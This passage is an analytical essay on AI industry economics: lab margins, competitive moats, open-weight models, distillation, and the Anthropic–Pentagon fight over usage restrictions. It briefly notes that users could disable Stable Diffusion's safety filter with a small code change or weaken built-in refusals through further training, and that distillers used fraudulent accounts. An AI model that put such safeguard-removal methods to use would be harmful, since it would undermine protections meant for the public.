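These loans did not convert into shares because conversion would have taken Amazon above its 12 percent ownership limit, which suggests that its stake is close to 12 percent. A stake of that size would be worth about $116 billion at the May valuation of $965 billion, more than the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon over the next decade. Amazon must also pay for buildings, chips and electricity out of that spending. Its equity may therefore be worth more to it than the compute contract, which may matter to Amazon partly because it helps Anthropic grow. Google's ownership limit is 14.99 percent, and either company can waive its own limit.

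Profits from such stakes need the same caution as revenue. Microsoft reported $6.5 billion of net gains on OpenAI in fiscal 2026, mainly because OpenAI's reorganization and new investors changed the book value of Microsoft's stake. It had recorded losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the previous two years, so its net gain over the three years was about $0.2 billion. The distortion is even larger for the labs. Anthropic's official loss for the first half of 2026 was $80 billion, nearly all of it from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding this and a few other items, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

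Investing in a customer also concentrates risk. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose a large buyer, any money OpenAI owed it and the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time. It would still have the data centers, which are worth more the more easily other customers can use them. Nvidia is safer because it has already sold the chips by the time a lab fails, although its suppliers would still expect it to honor $390 billion of orders.

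## What protects model developers from rivals

Model developers can pay their suppliers only if they charge customers well above the cost of running a model, which they can do only while rivals struggle to match them. Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's theory to this problem in 2024, and enough has happened since to check their forecast.

### Patents, secrecy and six assets

Azoulay and colleagues expected patents to give model developers little protection from rivals. Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in a public paper in 2017. Much of machine learning may also be too abstract to patent, and the technology changes faster than patent offices work.

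Secrecy offered better protection. A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data and methods to itself. People learn some of the skill, such as sensing which settings will work, by working next to somebody who has it. But secrecy weakens as engineers change jobs and take what they know with them.

Meta lost control of the weights of its Llama model in March 2023, when a copy appeared on the message board 4chan about a week after the company began taking requests for access. By the end of that year, 30 percent of new language models from startups and academic groups were derived from Llama. A leaked Google memo warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". Customers still kept adopting the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which suggests that having a good model's weights is not enough to compete with these companies.

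Azoulay and colleagues listed six complementary assets that a rival would also need:

| Asset | How it could hold rivals back |
|---|---|
| Compute | Training costs rise with the size of the model |
| Serving | By one informal estimate, running ChatGPT cost more each week than training GPT-4 had |
| Safety and governance | Buyers and regulators may trust firms with a record of testing |
| Benchmarks | Large developers help build the tests on which people compare models |
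| Training data | Small firms can't afford to license or clean enough of it |
| Data from users | Feedback improves the model, and a better model attracts more users |

Azoulay and colleagues were least sure about data from users, since it was too early to tell whether feedback would give large firms a lasting lead. Large technology companies held most of the other assets, so they forecast that a few firms would control the models and newcomers would be left with the applications. They also considered it possible that the decisive asset had not yet appeared and might belong to a company that had not yet been founded.

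They cited the economist Joshua Gans for that possibility. He agrees that rivals can imitate models but doubts that these six assets will decide the winner. Gans compares AI with the early internet. In the 1990s many people, including Gans, expected the telecom companies that owned the wires into people's homes to control the internet economy, and regulators worked to open up those wires. By the time the regulators succeeded, nobody thought the telecom companies would win. Google, which did not exist when the worry began, won by solving the internet's biggest problem, information overload. Gans expects the winner in AI to solve AI's biggest problem. He admits he has no idea what that problem is, though false answers and safety are among the candidates. His prediction is hard to test, because one can always decide what the biggest problem was after somebody has won.

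### Newcomers and their market shares

The forecast was right that a few firms would control the most advanced models, but wrong about newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no large data centers of their own when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and they now compete with Google for the lead. They got their computing power from established firms that bought stakes in them, whereas Teece had advised innovators to be the ones buying minority stakes.

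Model developers' market shares have moved a lot. OpenAI's leaked accounts and Anthropic's filing imply that Anthropic had about 26 percent of the two companies' combined revenue in 2025 and roughly 46 percent in the first half of 2026. The second figure may be too high because Anthropic, unlike some other labs, books the full price of sales through clouds, according to a Futurum Group report from before the filing. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the corporate card company Ramp showing that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026.

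InterCapital, an investment firm, reported that Claude received 42 to 54 percent of business spending on AI for coding, compared with about 21 percent for OpenAI. It did not name the survey behind these figures, but they match those of Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, which makes Claude.

These shifts also suggest that feedback from users is not a strong barrier to rivals. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, but OpenAI's lead with the public did not keep it ahead with businesses. Feedback could still be an advantage within a single line of work, since a conversation about dinner recipes may do little to improve a programming tool.

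### What the 85 percent margin leaves out

Kahn reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore 85 percent. As the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* suggests, this is serious evidence against the view that the labs sold every response at a loss.

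The margin leaves out most of Anthropic's computing bill. Sacra's figures imply a total bill of about $8.9 billion for those six months. Even if the whole $2.4 billion was for computing, another $6.5 billion of computing went to other uses, chiefly research and training. Kahn's figure for research computing alone, $9.7 billion, is higher than Sacra's total and probably includes other research costs. About 45 percent of revenue remains after all computing costs. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a data firm for investors, had used computing data to estimate a margin of about 44 percent.

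The 85 percent is what Anthropic earns on one more sale, since an extra customer does not add to the cost of training. The 45 percent is a better guide to the whole business, because a lab that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model. A drug company also spends heavily on discovery and little on each pill, but a patent protects its drug for years, and Anthropic has no comparable protection.

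A lab's gross margin also depends on how it accounts for a reseller's cut. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, the provider keeps $20 and serving the model costs $15. If the lab counts the $20 as a selling expense, its gross margin is 85 percent. If it counts the $20 as a direct cost, the margin is 65 percent. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 imply a gross margin of 43 percent, but that is a weak comparison because the two companies may classify their costs differently and OpenAI also serves a huge number of free users.

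Rivals can undercut a lab that has a wide margin. Suppose two labs have equally good models, serving each customer costs 15, and each lab has already spent 40 per customer on training. A lab has to charge 55 to recover all its costs, but once it has paid for training, it gains from any sale above 15. Competition can therefore push the price well below 55, so high margins last only while customers see a difference between models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter by a former Goldman Sachs analyst, expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's margin when it sets its prices.

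### Prices and switching

Anthropic has already had to lower some prices. Price reductions on new model versions and contract discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If customers had used the models just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52 percent instead of 47 percent. But they would probably have used them less, since lower prices make the models worth using for more tasks.

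Anthropic's prices have fallen quickly, but the lab can still charge a premium for its best model. Labs charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. In August 2025, Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens sent and $75 per million written. Sacra lists its successor, Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, while Fable 5.1, for the most demanding projects, costs $10 and $50.

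Customers can leave easily. Roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut back or quit with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's own commitments, almost all for compute, came to about $900 billion.

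The filing's most impressive evidence of loyalty is a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much as they did then. This measure can rise while a lab's share of its customers' AI spending falls. A company that spent 10 on AI last year, all of it on Claude, might spend 200 this year, 90 of it on Claude. Retention for that customer would be 900 percent, but Claude's share of its AI spending would have fallen from 100 to 45 percent. Sacra reports that many companies use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out.

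The number of large customers is harder to dismiss as evidence of protection from rivals. Tully notes that 11,900 customers now spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 a year earlier. The five largest still account for about a quarter of its revenue, so it could lose a lot if a few of them switched.

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter from 144 percent in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to users' dislike of several versions of Opus and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, suggests that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be nearing saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, a lab's protection from rivals lasts about as long as its lead in quality, and a few disappointing releases are enough to weaken it.

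Anthropic plans to keep a lead by having its models do more of the research that produces the next models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to rivals if this fails. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes an amendment in which the company says it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Unlike the six assets, such a lead would grow by itself, because the best model would help build a better one before rivals caught up.

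SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that sells to investors, similarly argues that high margins let Anthropic extend its lead. The weakness of both arguments is that OpenAI and Google can also use their profits and models for research, so the outcome depends on how large the gap is when the acceleration begins.

### Open-weight models after Meta

The best open-weight models, which now come mostly from Chinese labs, are some months behind the best closed ones. They limit what closed labs can charge, even if most customers never use an open model. Suppose a law firm gains 100 when a closed model drafts a contract and 80 when an open one does, and several hosting companies will run the open model for 10. The closed lab can charge at most 30, because above that the firm is better off with the open model. If the open model becomes just as good at drafting contracts, the most the closed lab can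 charge falls to 10.

A lab with a lead of a few months can charge a premium only for work where the latest improvement matters. It earns little extra on a simple summary but may earn a great deal more on a week-long programming project. Matt Rogers, chief executive of a customer company, told Axios that some open models were "as good without the price tag". Azoulay and colleagues advised caution about such comparisons. In one early test on kidney medicine, open models trailed GPT-4 and Claude 2 by far more than public rankings suggested.

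Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, compared with 405 billion for Llama 3.1, the large open model of 2024. Customers who worry about sending data to China can use an American host such as Fireworks, which runs Kimi K3 on US servers and keeps none of the data. The coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi. With open weights, a company like Cursor can train its own version, control its costs and avoid paying Anthropic for every request.

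Azoulay and colleagues had hoped that Meta would support open models. They reasoned that a "rogue" giant might give its models away because it earned its money elsewhere and would gain free improvements, a good reputation and talented staff in return. They also warned that Meta could change its mind. Gans never believed that an established company would give everything away.

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in April 2026, though Meta hoped to open later versions. Gans was therefore right about Meta, at least for its leading model. But Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have had the effect that Azoulay and colleagues wanted from a rogue giant, though they could close their models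 too.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from a model without a leaked copy of it. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its original form, the student sees the probability the teacher gives each possible next word. If the teacher gives "car" 55 percent and "vehicle" 40 percent, the student learns that both words fit, which it could not learn from "car" alone.

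An outside company usually gets only the teacher's finished text, so it sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. At Opus 5.5's price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20,000, and the questions, at 100 tokens each, would add $400.

Stanford researchers built Alpaca, one of the models that followed the Llama leak, for less than $600 in 2023. They collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train a small version of Llama to follow instructions. They still needed Llama, which had cost Meta far more. Distillation like this saves a company the work of finding good answers, but it does not replace the first stage of training on huge quantities of text. It therefore narrows a lab's lead, but rivals still need compute.

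Labs distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors distill those models. The terms of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It added that a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards.

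Labs that object to distillation, in which a student model is trained on another model's outputs, themselves trained on books and articles without asking, and they defend this as fair use. Many authors see the two practices as the same, because in both a company learns without permission from work that somebody else paid for and may sell a competing product. If the labs are right that learning patterns from text differs from copying it, then a student model is also only learning patterns. Novelists could also make the labs' complaint about free riding, that fewer people will invest in good work if others can use it for free.

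Labs have two reasons for treating the distillation of their models differently from their own training on books. A distiller agreed to terms that forbid distillation when it opened an account, while a company that buys a novel and scans it has usually made no promise to the author. A distilled model also does the same job as the original model and can take its customers, but a model trained on a novel does not replace that novel.

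The substitution argument is the better of the two, and it resembles the Third Circuit's reasoning against Ross, which used Westlaw's headnotes to build a rival search tool. But a lab that relies on it accepts that copying is worse when the product competes with its source, which weakens the lab's own defense against newspapers. The contract argument creates a similar problem, since publishers have begun to prohibit AI crawling in their own websites' terms.

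Other differences favor the authors. They own copyright in their work, while developers probably own no rights in what their models write, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* argued. A distiller also usually pays the normal price for a model's answers, though it may use false accounts to get them, whereas many website owners got nothing when labs copied their pages. But a lab is in a stronger position than an author to demand a high price. Leaving one novel out of the training data hardly changes a model, while losing access to a frontier model could set a distiller back by months, unless another lab's model would do as well.

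The law gives labs little protection, so they rely on secrecy. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of the reasons. A rival training a model on its outputs could then copy the final answers but not the steps that led to them.

### Who answers for the result

If rivals can match a model within months, the profit may go to the companies that turn models into finished products. Hydari and Muzaffar study firms that sell specialized AI for fields such as accounting, law and medicine. These firms used to sell a complete package that connected to the customer's data, organized the work and kept the records. General-purpose agents like Claude or ChatGPT can now do part of this by calling separate tools, so some investors advise specialized firms to give up their own screens and menus and become tools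 that an agent calls.

Hydari and Muzaffar warn that this can give away the most valuable asset. An auditor's opinion is worth paying for because a licensed accountant signs it, follows required procedures and keeps evidence that will stand up in court. AI makes the license, procedures and evidence more productive, and nobody could rely on the AI's conclusion without them, so these assets are cospecialized with AI in Teece's sense. Muzaffar works in the industry, at Ensi.ai.

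The argument does not cover everything a specialized firm does. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) proposes judging each task by how hard the result is to check and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. Dates pulled from an invoice are easy to check, and it matters little who extracted them, so an agent can buy that service anywhere. An audit opinion is hard to check, and the accountant can't hand over responsibility for it. Legal work often includes both kinds of task, so a firm could let an agent request a first draft but keep control of the documents it files.

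A company that becomes a tool for someone else's agent depends on the agent's owner, even if they connect through an open standard. The owner can build its own version, send customers to a competitor, or watch which functions people use most and copy them. The major labs say they do not train on business customers' data by default, but where the terms allow it, a lab could train on a specialized firm's traffic, which would be distillation in the opposite direction.

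Labs have started to enter these markets directly. Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which competes with Spellbook, a company that sells contract-review software. Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic's hold on Spellbook as a customer was weak because Spellbook could switch suppliers, but switching did not stop Anthropic from competing with it.

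This fits the accountability argument only in part. A lawyer can check a suggested contract change fairly quickly, so Hydari and Muzaffar would expect a lab to be able to take over that work. But the lawyer who uses Spellbook signs the contract advice, not Spellbook itself, so the cospecialized asset belongs to the law firm. A software company has that asset only if its product has become the official record or an accepted part of the procedure. Thomson Reuters is in a better position because it has Westlaw and many law firm customers, and it negotiated a partnership to connect its legal assistant, CoCounsel, to Anthropic's models.

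Professional firms have the strongest claim to own the asset. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC builds it into work for clients, including an insurance underwriting process that PwC says it cut from 10 weeks to 10 days. Labs have good reason to let such firms sign off on the work, since Sacra notes that Anthropic's filing warns of catastrophic liabilities that could exceed its insurance.

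Competition between accounting firms affects how much of the savings from AI they keep. Suppose a client pays 100 for an audit that costs the accounting firm 70 in wages, and AI replaces half of those wages for a fee of 5. The firm's cost falls from 70 to 40, a saving of 30. If only one firm may sign the audit, it can keep the whole saving. If four firms may sign and all of them use AI, the client can bargain the audit fee down to around 70 and get most of the benefit. In both cases the AI developer gets 5, because a second lab would do the work for 6.

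## Who can impose rules on how AI is used

Nvidia earns a large share of the profit from AI but has no say in how people use it, because it sells its chips outright and their owners can run anything on them. Model developers earn a smaller share but try to exert more control by publishing *usage policies*, contract terms that forbid certain uses of their models, such as building weapons or spying on people.

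Market position gives a party the power to set rules if it meets three conditions:

1. It controls something that others can't readily replace.
2. It can detect a breach.
3. It can withdraw supply at a cost it can bear.

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 to a customer and the best substitute is worth 80, so the customer would lose 20 if the supplier cut off access. The customer could gain 5 by using the service in a way the supplier forbids. If the supplier catches half of all breaches and always cuts off the offender, the customer loses 10 on average from a breach, so obeying is the better choice. Any one of three changes would make the breach worthwhile. The average loss falls to 2.5 if a rival's service improves to 95, and to 2 if the supplier catches only one breach in ten. It also falls to 2 if the supplier still catches half but cuts off only one offender in five because it needs the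 money.

So a customer with no other reason to obey will do so when the chance of detection, times the chance of withdrawal, times the loss from withdrawal, exceeds the gain from the forbidden use. If any of the three factors is zero, the threat of withdrawal gives the customer no reason to obey. This calculation leaves out damages for breach of contract and customers who keep a promise because they made it. It also applies only to customers who have accepted the rule. A customer that would gain 30 from the forbidden use would rather switch to the substitute, and lose 20, than accept the rule. The US military made that kind of choice in 2026.

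### What a lab can enforce on its own service

A lab has the most control when it runs the model itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic protects the public version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it, and requires users to follow its policy.

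Refusals are the cheapest sanction for a lab, because it turns down one request and keeps the customer, but they are crude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to get it suitable access.

Banning an account is a harsher penalty but easier to get around. Anthropic accused Chinese labs of using thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude. If so, closing one account would hardly have slowed them. An honest business that loses its account can usually switch to another lab's model.

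A lab can also choose its customers before it releases a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials first and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, although in February President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The agencies presumably thought they couldn't get an equivalent model elsewhere, and a lab loses this leverage once a rival catches up.

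### What Anthropic would not drop

Trump's order came out of a dispute over two restrictions. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as agreements to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

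Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

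Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to stay within the law offered too little protection. The department replied that private companies should have no veto over lawful military operations. It has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. That argument is weakest on surveillance, because elected legislators may not yet have considered what AI can do.

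On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the department would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and essential.

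Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws.

### Could the military replace Claude?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". That reliance gave Anthropic some leverage, which the government tacitly acknowledged by allowing six months for the phase-out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period, although it had offered several times to help move the department to another supplier.

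But the Pentagon had alternatives readily available. OpenAI made a deal with it hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. By September 10 about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, Michael told reporters, and the work on Palantir's Maven system, which sorts and analyzes military intelligence, had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had planned to finish by the end of August. It stopped using Claude only around the start of October because the model was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which cites a BBC story.

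Michael said that soldiers liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that xAI's Grok was faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both have an interest in saying so, since Michael made the decision and Palantir sells the system. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed those systems, which did not allow agents or a connection to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models. Either way, the military needed about seven months to replace its main supplier, an inconvenient delay but too short to force a government to accept a rule.

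### Could Anthropic detect a breach?

Anthropic could not tell whether the military was obeying its policy. After delivering each model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores. No one rebutted the company's evidence on this.

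The only example in the record of Anthropic asking about a particular operation is a remark by an executive to a software vendor. Michael counted it as a reason for distrust. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question.

Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore promises that the military would have had to keep on its own. They might still have mattered, because officials who learned of a forbidden program could have cited the contract against it, and a leak would have embarrassed the department more than if the contract had allowed the program. But such a rule is much weaker than a safeguard that blocks a request as it arrives.

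In his memo justifying the designation, Michael took the opposite view of Anthropic's power, warning that the company might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a war. By the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still worried that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a model before delivery. The department's tests before each deployment might catch this, but Michael did not discuss them in the memo.

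### What refusing cost

The contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year, a little over half a day of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate.

The punishment cost Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to stop. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense-related clients and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That estimate comes from a party to a lawsuit. The company's continued growth shows that most customers stayed, though a court had suspended Hegseth's ban on contractors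 by the end of March.

Rival labs gained from Anthropic's ouster. Google and xAI also did more work with the department, and Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that small defense startups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors. OpenAI said its contract had red lines of its own. Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the customer, dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists among the court papers.

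The labs are in a similar position to the ten archives. Suppose two labs each get 5 from military work, and each would gain another 4 if a restriction held. If both insist on the restriction, the military has to accept it, and each lab gets 9. If only one gives way, it takes all the work and gets 10, while the other gets nothing. So each is tempted to give way, and if both do, each gets 5. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

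### The August ruling and the September ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. She found that the designation did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The evidence on motive included an email Michael sent on March 4, a day after the formal designation, in which he wrote "we are very close here" about a new contract.

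Lin's ruling protects a lab from punishment for speaking about its restrictions, but it doesn't require customers to accept them, so the department remained free to choose another supplier.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority held that "manipulate" and "deny" in the statute do not imply a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

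CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that honest license terms could now make any contractor a supply chain risk. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had backed Anthropic in court. The paper quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who wrote that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions the department finds unreasonable. If she is right, the better a supplier meets the second and third conditions for setting rules, the more likely it is to be deemed a risk. Anthropic was willing to enforce its restrictions but, according to Lin's findings, hardly able to.

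After the August ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. The court had not decided as of November.

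### Clouds and app stores

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have hurt the company more than losing every government sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic runs its models in their data centers. Taken literally, the ban would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, so the government could have used Anthropic's dependence on their data centers against it. Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order the ban, and the three companies kept offering Claude to customers outside defense work.

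Cloud providers set their own rules in acceptable-use terms, which every customer accepts. They can easily enforce these terms against a small customer, whose fees matter little to them, but it is much harder to enforce them against a frontier lab, which is one of their largest customers and can also buy from other clouds. SpaceXAI has more freedom to act against Anthropic, since their contract is easy to cancel and SpaceXAI sells a competing model.

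Cloud providers also have a limited view of what their customers do. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but it learned of the breach from the newspaper. It said it had checked its own business records but not the customer's data, to protect customers' privacy. The unit reportedly planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

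App stores have more power over app developers than cloud providers have over their customers, since most iPhone owners get all their apps from Apple. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Apple and Google removed the social network Parler from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting its site. Parler found another host in about a month, but Apple let the app back in that spring only after Parler had tightened its moderation.

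Apple and Google have acted less readily over AI. Both stores forbid sexual content, yet in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in them that could undress people in photographs. The companies then removed many of them. In the same month, people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualized images of women and children on X, which xAI also owns. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both apps, but X and Grok stayed in the stores while xAI restricted the feature. A store loses almost nothing by removing an obscure app, but removing X would have angered millions of users and a powerful owner.

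Removing a model from a cloud's *model catalog*, the list of models its customers can use, is simple and can be fast. On February 27, the US General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. Commercial clouds earn money from each model they list and have been slower to remove them. Microsoft added Grok to its catalog in May 2025, kept it there after Grok praised Hitler on X that July, and added a newer version in September.

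### Rules in content licenses

Content owners write rules on use into their licenses too. HarperCollins's contract with Microsoft limits how much of a book a model can reproduce in one answer. Anthropic agreed in its lawsuit with music publishers to keep filters that stop Claude from giving out their lyrics. Three agreements from late 2025 went further:

| Agreement | Rules on use | What followed |
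|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Songs stay inside Udio's service, with filters and fingerprinting | Udio switched off downloads at once, then reopened them for 48 hours after users protested |
| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | No downloads for free accounts and a monthly cap for most paying ones; artists choose whether users may imitate their voice or likeness | Suno promised to replace its models with licensed ones; Universal and Sony kept suing it |
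| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Over 200 characters allowed in Sora, OpenAI's video generator; no actors' faces or voices | OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney's planned $1 billion investment fell through |

Music labels care about downloads because songs made on Udio could otherwise be released on Spotify and compete with theirs. The download ban in Universal's contract gives it some of the protection against a flood of competing works that authors have so far failed to win in court. Attribution clauses in news licenses similarly protect publishers, since a credited answer may bring readers to their sites.

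The labels meet the second condition well because they can hear what a music generator produces and search streaming services for copies. Their position on the first and third conditions is mixed. Udio and Suno had allegedly trained on the labels' recordings already, so a label that ends a license can only revive its lawsuit and withhold new songs. Its rules also last only as long as the product. Disney's rules for Sora, for example, stopped applying when OpenAI gave up the product.

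Content licenses seldom address harm to the wider public because owners have little reason to accept a lower price for such terms. Suppose a publisher would license its archive for 6, but the developer would accept a ban on surveillance uses only if the price fell to 2. The publisher would give up 4 for a ban that benefits the public. The developer can usually do without any one archive, so it may refuse the ban and sign with another publisher. Protections for likeness are narrow for the same reason. Warner's agreement gives its artists a say over the use of their voices, but it does not protect a person whose voice a fraudster has cloned.

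Disney's agreement was a partial exception, because OpenAI promised age-appropriate policies and controls against illegal or harmful videos. Disney's interest overlapped with the public's, since a vile video of Mickey Mouse damages the brand. The promise did not have to cover harms unconnected to Disney, such as fake election footage.

### Why published weights defeat all three kinds of control

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't cut off access to them, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. It also can't see when someone running the model on private hardware breaks its rules, because it doesn't receive their prompts.

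Meta's license for Llama forbade military use. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese researchers, some from the army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot on an early version of Llama. Meta called the use unauthorized but could not switch the chatbot off.

Cloud providers lose control because a customer banned by one can take the same model file to another. Removing a model from a sharing site does little once people have copied it. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face, and other users soon uploaded copies.

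Content owners lose control when a model runs outside a hosted service, because their rules are enforced through that service. A music generator can block downloads only if it generates the songs on its own servers. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images, but users who ran the model on their own computers could turn the filter off with a small change to the code. Additional training can also weaken refusals that the developer built into the weights.

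A model's size restores some control over how it is used. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most users rent it from a host such as Fireworks, which can set terms and close accounts. But several hosts can offer the same model, and a well-funded user, such as an army or a large criminal group, can buy the hardware to run it.

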